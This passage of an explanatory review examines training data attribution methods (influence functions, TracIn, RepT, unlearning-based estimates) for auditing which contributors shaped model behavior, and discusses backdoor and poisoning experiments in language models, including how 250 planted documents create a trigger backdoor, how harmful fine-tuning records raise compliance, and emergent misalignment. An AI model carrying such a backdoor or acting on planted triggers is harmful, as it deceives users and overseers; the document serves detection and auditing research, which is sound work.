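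The corrected method uses about three times as much memory and computation as the version that assumes plain gradient descent. Both store a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so Deng and colleagues tracked small random subsets of the language models' parameters and averaged the scores from ten subsets.

### Failures on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training small add-on matrices. One training set contained 20 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, and 230 harmless examples. The 20 harmful examples clearly had a large joint influence. Fine-tuning on the full set raised the share of new harmful requests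 that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24% to 90.48%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%.

For each compliant answer, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked training record was one of the 20. Picking at random would succeed 8% of the time. On Llama 2, the success rate was 0.1% for gradient similarity, 0.3% for LiSSA, and 7.3% for DataInf, an approximation of the influence function that needs less computation. Comparing the model's internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. When the model explained how to commit insider trading, gradient similarity and LiSSA traced the answer to an explanation of linear regression.

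A success rate so far below chance suggests that a few harmless records with large gradients ranked first for almost every query. Scaling the gradients to equal length, as TrackStar does, might have prevented this. The three methods did much better when half of the records were harmful, with success rates of at least 92.5% on Llama 2.

Li and colleagues also asked whether the top-ranked record belonged to the same category as the query. The influence methods' success rates were 94% to 99% on arithmetic problems, but only 14% to 54% on grammatical transformations and 27% to 44% on emotions. The methods also did poorly at matching backdoor triggers. These tests assume that the most influential record shares the query's category or trigger, but the researchers didn't check this by removing records. The assumption favors similarity-based methods, which also flagged the harmless decoys among the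 poisoned science questions. Even for the harmful requests, comparing representations put only 51% of the 20 records in the top 20 on Llama 2, and 16% on Mistral.

Li and colleagues blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence, and the fact that a change in parameters does not necessarily produce a matching change in behavior. The failure on the harmful records is hard to dismiss because the researchers knew those records had caused the behavior.

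### Retraining without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen used pairs of GPT-2-type models for a stricter test. One model in each pair trained on a full corpus of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the other trained on the same corpus without the sentences that had a particular property. The researchers asked whether influence methods could trace the full model's extra successes to the removed sentences.

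Four of the properties were grammatical:

- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars"
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself"
- questions such as "Which girls ran?"
- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation

The others were facts that linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For these, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and often sentences that mentioned only the rarer one. They also trained a pair of models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, because their main corpus supported few of the facts.

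Removing the sentences strongly affected grammar but had less effect on facts. In the 5.6-billion-token models, accuracy on "anymore" and similar words fell from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. The model trained on all of Wikipedia correctly recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. The model trained without the source sentences failed on 261 of these but still recalled the other 400 or so, even though the researchers had removed every source sentence they identified. The filter may have missed some sentences, and some correct answers may have come from other associations.

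The researchers scored 5 million sentences with each of three methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity. For each sentence $z$, they calculated the contrast

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the correct test sentence and $s^-$ is the same sentence with an error. Subtracting removes whatever influence the two share, such as the effect of their common words. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the target property, using the best of the three methods.

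| Property | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 86% |
| Questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, main corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently last. Word matching found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time and equaled the best influence method on questions, but it did worse on everything else. Scoring the correct sentence alone, without a contrasting sentence, worked almost as well for some properties, but not for reflexives or words such as "anymore", so an auditor should compare the behavior with a close alternative where one exists.

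Many of the top-ranked grammar sentences without the target property contained a related construction, as in "The boy hurt his knee", that could also help a model learn reflexives. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This looks more like an artifact of the method. The researchers attribute it to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. A contributor of many short records could therefore receive undue credit or blame.

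Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences with a property, which shows what those sentences did together, but they did not remove the top-ranked sentences to see whether they mattered more than others. The two models in each pair also saw their data in different orders, and the researchers used one random seed, so some of the test cases may have changed by chance. They acknowledge the single seed and cite a 2025 study by Bruno Mlodozeniec and others on how sensitive leave-one-out effects are to randomness in training.

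### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) suggests that attribution methods often disagree, so an auditor who finds retraining too expensive may not be able to rely on agreement between methods instead. The researchers compared 12 methods on seven base models, which they fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Rank correlations between methods of different types were low, and those between gradient and text-embedding methods were negligible.

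The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two records another method would rank higher. Methods of the same type often did so with over 75% accuracy, even when their rank correlation was negligible. The researchers interpret this as agreement on the relative importance of individual records. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a reversed ranking counts as a successful prediction. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero means that the rankings matched for some queries and were reversed for others. In an audit, a reversed ranking could confuse a contributor who encouraged a behavior with one who discouraged it.

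The study didn't retrain any models, so it can't show which method is right when they disagree. Agreement between two gradient methods doesn't prove they are right either, because they may share the same fault.

### Deleting and rewriting the top records

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the highest- and lowest-ranked records by retraining. Using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they scored fine-tuning records with EK-FAC for their influence on abstention (declining to answer an unanswerable question). They then changed 2.5% of the records and retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order. In separate runs, they deleted the selected records, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers. They used randomly chosen records as a control.

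Deleting or doubling the selected records had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent trend. Rewriting the answers in those records had much stronger effects. The models abstained more when the new answers declined and less when they complied, and both effects were substantially larger than when the researchers rewrote random records.

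The same pattern appeared when they scored records for refusal of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard safety test where higher scores are safer, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.841 before any change.

| Change to 2.5% of records | Records ranked as encouraging refusal | Random records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

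Deleting the records that supposedly encouraged refusal did less damage than deleting random ones. This agrees with Rosser and Lee's finding that filtering by score often works no better than filtering at random. One possible reason is that the remaining records teach the same behavior. The choice of measure may also contribute, because Luo and colleagues scored records by their influence on the probability of sample answers but judged the retrained models by their actual behavior.

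Deletion is the relevant test for an audit because it corresponds to the influence a contributor actually had. Rewriting shows the influence they could have had by giving different answers. It may help a developer decide which records to protect from tampering, but it doesn't justify blaming a contributor for the answers they gave.

### Small models as stand-ins

Retraining a small model takes far less compute than retraining a large one, but it may not show which contributors matter to the large model. The study of agreement between methods offers limited support for using small models, because the pattern of agreement changed little between models of 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. However, that pattern could stay the same even if the influential records changed in kind, and Grosse and colleagues saw such a change between their smallest and largest models.

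The Copenhagen experiments provide more direct evidence because they repeated the removals at several scales. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after the researchers removed the sentences with each property and retrained.

| Training tokens | Reflexive pronouns | Words such as "anymore" | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | +3.6 | −16.0 | −9.2 |
| 130 million | −2.7 | −15.0 | −2.5 |
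| 1.3 billion | −44.2 | −27.0 | −11.5 |
| 5.6 billion | −25.1 | −32.0 | −14.2 |

At the smallest scale, removing the sentences with reflexive pronouns appeared to help. At 1.3 billion tokens, removing them lowered accuracy by 44 points. The models up to that scale had the same architecture, so the difference came from the amount of training text and chance variation, not the number of parameters. The model trained on the least text had barely learned the construction, with 58% accuracy where guessing gives 50%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

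A stand-in model must therefore at least show the behavior being audited. Even then, one small model isn't enough to predict the size of an effect. Retraining at several scales would show whether the effect is stable, growing or shrinking. Repeating each run with different seeds would show how much of the change is noise.

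## Removing whole artists and sources

Retraining a model without each artist or other contributor in turn takes one training run per contributor. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided most of that computation by designing an image generator from which they could remove any contributor without retraining. They found that the generator's images depend less on any one contributor as the training set grows.

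### A model built for removal

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, predicting the noise in the current image at each step. Dai and Gifford separately trained a group of diffusion models, called an ensemble, each on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every model trained on the artist's work, then generated the image again from the same starting noise.

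Switching off one artist's models must not remove another artist as well, so each artist's work goes to a different combination of models, all of the same size. With four models, artist A's work might go to models 1 and 2, artist B's to models 1 and 3, and so on through the six possible pairs. Removing A leaves models 3 and 4, and every other artist's pair includes at least one of them. In general, $n$ models can accommodate up to $\binom{n}{n/2}$ artists if $n$ is even. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, mostly used 22 models, enough for 705,432 contributors.

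The models left running were not trained on the removed artist's work. But turning off about half the ensemble can alter the image even if the artist had no influence. A small change is therefore good evidence that the image didn't depend on the artist's work, while a large change is weaker evidence that it did. In the 2024 version, the artwork ensembles also shared a network from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to compress the pictures. Removing an artist leaves this network in place, and it may have been trained on some of the same art.

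### Dependence falls as the data grows

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed every contributor in turn and measured how much the image changed. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius:

$$r(y) = \max_i\, d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the original image, $y_{-i}$ is the image generated without contributor $i$, and $d$ is the distance between them. Distance was measured both by comparing pixels and by using a separate vision model to compare the images' content. If the radius is close to zero, no single contributor was needed for that image.

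The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. In 16 of them, each image was its own contributor. In six, each contributor was a person in the photographs, and removal took out every picture of that person. In the last two, each contributor was an artist. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. Training-set size accounted for 85% of the variation in radius when they compared pixels, and 59% when they compared content.

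The smaller of the two art ensembles was trained on 1,336 artworks by 744 artists. One of its images most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work changed the image significantly. The larger ensemble was trained on 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists. One of its images most resembled a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

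For artists, the evidence for a decline comes from these two ensembles, whose collections differ in subject as well as size. The average artist also supplied a smaller share of the larger collection. To test whether this smaller share explained the decline, Dai and Gifford divided handwritten digits into 96 random groups, so that each removal took out about the same share at every training-set size. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. This result may not apply to artists, however, because random groups of digits are much alike and an artist's style may be unique.

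Dai and Gifford also checked the trend with 1,282 ordinary diffusion models trained from scratch. For sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, they trained one model on the full set and another for each digit left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, so the decline is not just a product of the ensemble design. But this doesn't show that switching off models and retraining give the same answer for each image. The 2024 version compared the two approaches more directly, though only in aggregate. For each of 1,024 generated images, they checked whether any of the eight most influential training images was also among the eight most similar. This was true for 272 images when they switched off models and 283 when they retrained, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The totals could be this close even if the two approaches identified different training images as influential.

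Some generated images didn't depend on any single contributor. Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white, so that two generated images could match exactly. Each contributor was a random group of about 316 digits. Of 3,731 generated images, 14 stayed identical whichever contributor they removed.

These results seem to conflict with the good test scores of many attribution methods. Dai and Gifford's explanation is that researchers usually test a method by removing much of the data it ranks as influential. A method can pass that test even when no single contributor matters.

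### When the most similar image is not a cause

Artists who suspect that a model has used their work often point to a resemblance. Dai and Gifford tested this evidence by finding the training image closest to each generated one, then generating again without that training image's contributor. If the new image is still closest to the same training image, the resemblance didn't depend on that contributor.

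Let $p_1$ be the share of cases in which the closest training image stays the same after this removal. Some matches change by chance, so the researchers also removed a random other contributor and measured the share that stayed the same, $p_2$. The false attribution rate is $p_1/p_2$. If 60% of matches stay the same after removing the named contributor and 80% stay the same after removing a random one, the rate is 75%.

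The rate rose almost steadily as the training set grew. According to Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a trade blog post on image licensing, the published charts show a rate approaching 100%. The 2024 version found a similar pattern with another measure. In large training sets, removing the contributor of the most similar image often changed the result no more than removing any other contributor.

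"False" here means only that the contributor wasn't necessary. As with any leave-one-out test, if two contributors supply nearly identical paintings, an attribution to either of them may count as false.

### Ordinary models and text

Dai and Gifford's largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial image generators may train on a billion. The researchers expect dependence on single contributors to be even lower at that scale, but this relies on extrapolating their power law far beyond their data. The ensemble may also behave differently from a single large model, because averaging many predictions probably dilutes whatever one model has memorized. Ordinary image generators sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work that found this in about one in a million generated images, even for models trained on about a billion images.

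The researchers suspect that dependence falls because large datasets are redundant, with many contributors supplying the features the model needs. If so, removing duplicates could make contributors easier to identify. The same decline would probably occur in language models, because the redundancy is in the data. MIT's announcement of the research, *When AI art has no author* (2026), calls this an open question.

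The evidence from text is mixed. In the Copenhagen experiments, the model often still recalled a fact after its source sentences were removed, but removing all examples of a grammatical construction could greatly reduce accuracy on it. Removing a contributor could have a similar effect if they were the only source of something the model needs. *Traceprop* reports that no attribution method scored above about 0.07 on the LDS for a fine-tuned language model with 160 million parameters. Its explanation is that a pretrained model barely depends on any single fine-tuning example, but the test was also too noisy to detect much dependence.

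Contributors can have a large combined influence even if removing any one of them changes nothing. As Dai told Yavuz for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), removing every artwork would leave no model at all.

### Estimating a group's influence by unlearning

An ordinary model has no separate parts to switch off. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead uses machine unlearning, a short extra training run meant to undo the effect of chosen data. For a basic image generator, the method works as follows.

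1. Add noise to an image from the group under study, then train the model to restore it toward similar images from other groups.
2. During the same run, penalize changes in the model's predictions for images from the other groups.
3. Measure how much less probable a generated image is under the altered model than under the original. The larger the drop, the more the group contributed to that image.

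The exact probability takes too long to compute, so Murata and colleagues used a standard lower bound on its logarithm. They tested the method first on a model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, 16 of which they ranked. For comparison, they retrained without each group in turn. The table shows how often each method agreed with retraining on the most influential group.

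| Method | Ten image classes | 16 artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| DAS, a gradient-based method | 71.6% | not tested |
| TRAK | 11.8% | not tested |
| Random choice | 10% | 6.3% |

GUDA took 2 hours for the image classes and 9 hours for the styles, compared with 208 and 46 hours for retraining. Most of the work is creating one altered model per group, and the auditor can then reuse those models for any generated image. At the speed reported for styles, preparing models for 744 artists would take about two weeks.

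The method was much worse at ordering the remaining groups. The rank correlation between its rankings and those from retraining was only 0.27 for classes and 0.24 for styles. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the researchers trained only one comparison model per group. The comparison models for styles also started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion model, so the test measured only what each style added during fine-tuning.

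Neither test grouped data by contributor. Each CIFAR-10 class shows a different kind of object, and the researchers chose a dataset with distinct styles, but real artists' work often overlaps. Any ranking puts some group first, so an auditor would also need to check how large that group's effect is.

### Sources of tabular data

*Traceprop* tests source-level verdicts on datasets about loans, criminal reoffending and bank marketing, but its sources are tables that supply certain columns, such as a person's credit history. Removing a source would take those columns out of many records instead of removing whole records, so these verdicts only partly resemble an audit of contributors.

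The method combines two quantities. The first is the size of the gradient for the source's columns on the case under study. The second is the source's share of the influence scores among the top-ranked training records, adjusted for how common the source is. The simple baseline uses only the gradient size. The table shows how often the top-ranked source was correct, averaged over sources.

| Dataset | Full method | Gradient size alone |
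|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Home Credit (loans) | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| Bank Marketing | 48.1% | 50.3% |

The influence scores clearly helped on COMPAS. *Traceprop* counts three of the four datasets as successes under a standard set in advance, a lead of more than five percentage points over the best simple baseline, but the lead on Home Credit was only 4.2 points. On Bank Marketing, the full method did worse than the baseline, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing four datasets. Bank Marketing began as a single table that the researcher later split, while the other datasets combined data from several original sources. That may explain the result, but a single failure is too little evidence for a general rule.

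### A negative correlation in a pricing study

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, tried to price training data by its usefulness. They divided examples of instructions, mathematics and programming into four sources each. For each subject, they compared the sources' influence scores with the change in a small model's performance when they retrained it without each source. Taken literally, the influence scores put the sources in nearly the reverse of the correct order, with rank correlations of −0.98 for instructions, −0.88 for mathematics and −0.94 for programming.

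Xu and colleagues suspect inaccurate curvature estimates and the small sample of 12 training examples per subject. But random errors would usually pull a correlation toward zero, not close to −1 in all three subjects. A simpler explanation is the sign convention. Their influence formula estimates how much giving a record more weight would raise the loss, so a helpful source gets a negative score, while their measure of usefulness is higher when a source improves performance. Accurate influence scores would therefore correlate negatively and strongly with usefulness. Reversing the sign would make the scores look excellent, which would match what Koh and colleagues found for summed scores in logistic regression, the type of model used here.

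Xu and colleagues give influence a 20% weight in the default combined score that sets the price, and higher influence raises the price. If the sign is wrong, this part of the formula pays harmful sources more than helpful ones. Removing one high-scoring source and retraining would show whether high scores indicate helpful or harmful sources.

The study is too small to support much of a conclusion about influence functions in large models. Its measure of usefulness is also questionable, because even the top source for each subject had a slightly negative value, meaning the small model did better without it.

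### How a rare contributor can still matter

A typical contributor can have almost no influence while a rare one has a great deal, because more data replaces common contributions but not unique ones. Suppose that an image depends on a feature that one contributor supplies, and that each of the other $N-1$ contributors has an independent chance $q$ of supplying it too. If one supplier is enough, the probability that the image needs this particular contributor is

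$$(1-q)^{N-1}$$

For a common feature with $q = 1\%$, the probability is 37% with 100 contributors and 0.004% with 1,000. For a feature that nobody else would supply, $q$ is zero and the probability is 100% regardless of the dataset's size. A secret trigger phrase is one such feature, which is why 250 documents could plant a hidden behavior in a large model.

Random samples of a model's output can easily miss a contributor of this kind. Dai and Gifford calculated their average radius from 25 to 100 images per ensemble. If one image in a million depends heavily on a single contributor, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.01% chance of including such an image. A behavior that requires a trigger may never appear in ordinary samples. To look for an outsized contributor, an auditor therefore has to prompt the model to produce the suspicious behavior and measure influence on that behavior.

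## Finding a few planted records

Researchers can test an attribution method against a known answer by planting records in a training set. They confirm that the records cause a behavior, then count how many the method finds.

Souly and colleagues provide the clearest example of a few records having a large effect. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. It was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. In fine-tuning, planted records also made Llama 3.1 8B comply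 with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of ordinary records from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The effect on a released model could be smaller. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add.

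The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If the other documents in the 260-billion-token training set had the same average length, the set would contain about 155 million documents, so an auditor would be looking for one document in about 620,000.

### Measuring a search

An attribution method ranks the training records, and the researchers check where the planted ones appear. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ records that are planted. It describes what an auditor would find after reading those records, but it depends on the choice of $k$.

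The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarizes the whole ranking. Researchers usually compute it by going down the list, noting the precision each time a planted record appears, and averaging. If there are $m$ planted records and the $i$-th one appears at rank $r_i$, then

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

With planted records at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.3, and the AUPRC is 0.77. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of records that are planted. A score of 0.1 is therefore chance level when a tenth of the records are planted, but about 100 times chance when one in a thousand is.

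Some studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted record ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random ranking scores 0.5 no matter how rare the planted records are, so a poor search can score well. In a training set of 155 million documents, a method with an AUROC of 0.99 would rank an average of 1.5 million ordinary documents above each planted one.

### Gradients and internal representations

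Gradient methods did very badly in a test by Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025). They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 records, 250 of them planted. In one task, the planted records taught a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers. In another, the planted records paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives the range of AUPRC across the three models. An AUPRC of 0.05 is chance.

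| Method | Backdoor records | Harmful records |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.04–0.06 | 0.09–0.22 |
| TracIn | 0.05–0.07 | 0.12–0.26 |
| LoGra | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05–0.21 |
| LESS | 0.05–0.11 | 0.59–0.73 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LESS is a form of gradient similarity that accounts for the optimizer and scales gradients to equal length. The scaling probably helped, because Li and colleagues found that records with short answers have larger gradients. It didn't help much with the backdoor, whose planted records closely resembled the ordinary ones.

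RepT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes while reading a text. For each record, it joins two such lists:

$$h(z) = \left[\,a_{\text{last}}(z),\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\,\right]$$

The first, $a_{\text{last}}$, is the representation of the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The second, $g_{\text{first}}$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer, which indicates how to change that representation to make the answer more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the record's $h$ and the query's, which compares their directions. Using both parts worked better than either alone. RepT also avoids gradients over billions of parameters. It took 22 minutes on Llama 2 7B, compared with 20 hours for the influence function.

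A near-perfect score here doesn't show that RepT measures influence. All the backdoor records contained the trigger and the ordinary ones didn't, so a method could score well just by detecting the trigger. An auditor who knew the trigger could have found the same records with a text search. A stricter test would include decoy records that contain the trigger but have normal answers.

### A test with decoys

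Li and colleagues, from the same university, included such decoys in their 2026 study of counterfactual specifications. They trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 ordinary science questions, 500 planted ones that taught wrong answers, and 500 decoys. In this experiment, switching the behavior measure from response loss to the answer-token score raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.481 to 0.872.

Even with the same answer-token score, gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS reached only 0.18 to 0.22. Gradient similarity differs from TracIn mainly in using one checkpoint instead of several. Once a model has learned the planted records well, their gradients are small, so most of TracIn's signal may have come from the earlier checkpoints.

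For each method, Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked records and retrained the model. The "margin" in the table is how far the wrong answer leads the best alternative.

| Records removed | Share of planted records removed | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| TRAK, answer-token score | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
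| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer-token score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All 500 planted records | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing three-quarters of the planted records worked as well as removing all of them, so an auditor doesn't have to find every one. But removing a fifth had no effect. If five contributors had each supplied 100 of the planted records, removing any one contributor's records would probably have changed nothing. The middle row is the least certain, because its results varied widely across the three training runs.

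The ranking of methods didn't hold for every model. TracIn with the answer-token score reached an AUPRC of 0.855 on Gemma 2 9B but only 0.464 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the backdoor worked 49% of the time. On Llama, plain similarity of representations did better, at 0.626. TracIn also flagged 19% of the decoys there, about twice as many as random picking would.

### Harmful records among safe lookalikes

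Decoys also occur naturally. Developers often train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, which look much like harmful requests paired with compliant answers. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe records into about 10,000 harmless ones, then repeated the test with safe lookalikes added. The table compares attribution methods, run on Llama 3.1 8B, with two safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognize harmful text. The figures are AUPRC, averaged over three sources of unsafe records.

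| Method | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity, equal length | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

EK-FAC was too computationally demanding to run on the 8-billion-parameter model. Its score on a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.609 to 0.334. The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals as unsafe.

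The classifiers read each record without using the trained model, so they don't measure influence. If harmful records look harmful, classifiers find them more accurately and with less compute than attribution does. Attribution is more useful when the records look harmless or when an auditor wants to know which of several harmful records affected the model.

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted 65 unsafe records from one collection and 121 safe lookalikes among 41,573 ordinary conversations. Llama Guard and their gradient-similarity attribution method did equally well by the usual measure, with 57 unsafe records in each top 100. For each method, the researchers removed its top 100 records and retrained Llama 3 8B. The model gave unsafe answers to 10 of 20 test prompts after they removed Llama Guard's picks, no better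 than before, and to 1 of 20 after they removed attribution's. Attribution may have picked the unsafe records that had more effect, although 20 prompts is a small test.

A second collection, with 97 unsafe records, gave a weaker result. The attribution method found more of them than any classifier, with an AUPRC of 0.52 compared with 0.445 for WildGuard. But removing the 100 records it ranked highest reduced unsafe answers only from 28 to 26 of 30, while a model trained without any of the planted records gave 20 unsafe answers.

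A long harmful answer makes a noisy query because most of its words are ordinary, and their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful ones. Pan and colleagues therefore used known unsafe training records as the query instead. To find them, they screened the whole training set with Llama Guard and had people confirm which of the fewer than 200 candidates were unsafe. Using these records as the query reduces the noise, but the auditor must already have found some of the unsafe records, and these count toward the detection score.

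The same researchers also tried a problem that safety classifiers don't cover. They added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 pairs of biographies and occupations, and used the model's biased answers as the query. The AUPRC was 0.474 on Llama 3 8B and 0.530 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.089 for similarity of text embeddings and about 0.015 for chance. Removing the 100 top-ranked examples and retraining narrowed the gap in how often the models recognized male and female physicians, from 16 to 14 percentage points on Llama and from 8 to 2 on Gemma.

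### Behaviors too broad for one example

Some behaviors, such as flattery or general malice, can appear in countless different answers. If the auditor uses one answer as the query, the top-ranked records may match its wording more than the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the trait itself as the behavior measure. They first find a direction $v$ in the model's internal representations that corresponds to the trait, for example by comparing representations of text that shows it with representations of text that doesn't. The behavior measure is then

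$$B(\theta) = v^\top a(x,\theta)$$

where $a(x,\theta)$ is the model's representation of a test input $x$. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, including the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as poor medical advice, behaves badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets, removed the records with the highest scores, and retrained. On all four datasets, their method reduced the model's "evil" score, as judged by another language model, more than ordinary influence functions did.

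A much faster version uses no gradients and scores each record by the product of $v$ and the record's representation. It scored 1,000 records in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and was often about as accurate. However, it can give a high score to a record that shows the trait but teaches the model nothing new, because the model already writes that way.

Half of the records in each dataset were bad, so these experiments provide little evidence about finding a rare contributor. They do suggest a way to form a query when an auditor can describe a behavior but can't capture it in one answer.

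### From one in ten to one in 620,000

The planted records in all these detection experiments were far more common than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would be in a pretraining corpus.

| Experiment | Planted records | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues, misaligned examples | half of each dataset | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, science questions | 500 | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, RepT | 250 | 5% |
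| Pan and colleagues, biased biographies | 150 | 1.5% |
| Jiao and colleagues, unsafe records | under 100 | under 1% |
| Pan and colleagues, unsafe records | 97 or 65 | 0.23% or 0.16% |
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 0.00016% |

(Pan and colleagues give their share of unsafe records as below 0.025%, but their own counts make it about ten times that.)

The difference matters because false alarms grow with the number of ordinary records. In the science-question experiment, TracIn's top 500 contained about 422 of the 500 planted records and 78 of the 4,500 others, or 1.7%. At the same rates, an auditor searching 155 million documents would flag about 211 of the 250 planted documents and 2.7 million ordinary ones, so only about one flagged document in 13,000 would be planted.

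RepT made far fewer errors. On average, its top 250 records for the backdoor in Llama 2 included 0.5 of the 4,750 ordinary records, an error rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, a search for 250 planted documents among 155 million would still produce about 16,000 false alarms. An auditor could set a stricter threshold, but a test with a few thousand ordinary records is too small to show how a method behaves at one error in a million. TRAK's collapse on Chang and colleagues' larger collection suggests that good results on a small test may not hold on a larger one.

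Combining scores by contributor could make up for much of this. Suppose that one contributor supplied all 250 planted documents and that TracIn's rates carried over. The audit would flag about 211 of that contributor's documents, compared with about 4 from someone who contributed 250 ordinary ones. The contributor would stand out even though nearly all the flagged documents across the whole dataset were ordinary.

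This works only if the planted documents are all under one name. If they were spread across 250 accounts, an auditor couldn't tell them from the false alarms. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across contributors, and the refusals in DATE-LM show that they aren't. A contributor who wrote only refusals could have most of their records flagged, and an auditor who relied on the count would accuse the wrong person.

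Computing time is another obstacle. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 260 billion tokens would take about 70 days on four processors.

### The need for a query

Every successful search above started from a behavior the researchers already knew about. In the science-question experiment, Li and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge. TracIn's AUPRC of 0.872 came from prompts that contained the trigger, paired with the wrong answer that the backdoor produces. It fell to 0.308 when they removed the trigger but kept the wrong answer, and to 0.061, below the 0.105 for random picking, when they kept the trigger but used the correct answer. The planted records lower the correct answer's score, so they had probably moved to the other end of the ranking.

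Ranking records by gradient size doesn't require a query, but it barely beat chance, with an AUPRC of 0.115. Only 8.5% of the top tenth were planted, slightly fewer than random picking found. Koh and Liang's method of scoring each record by its influence on its own loss doesn't need a query either. It worked for mislabeled emails, which are hard for a model to fit, but backdoor records are easy to fit.

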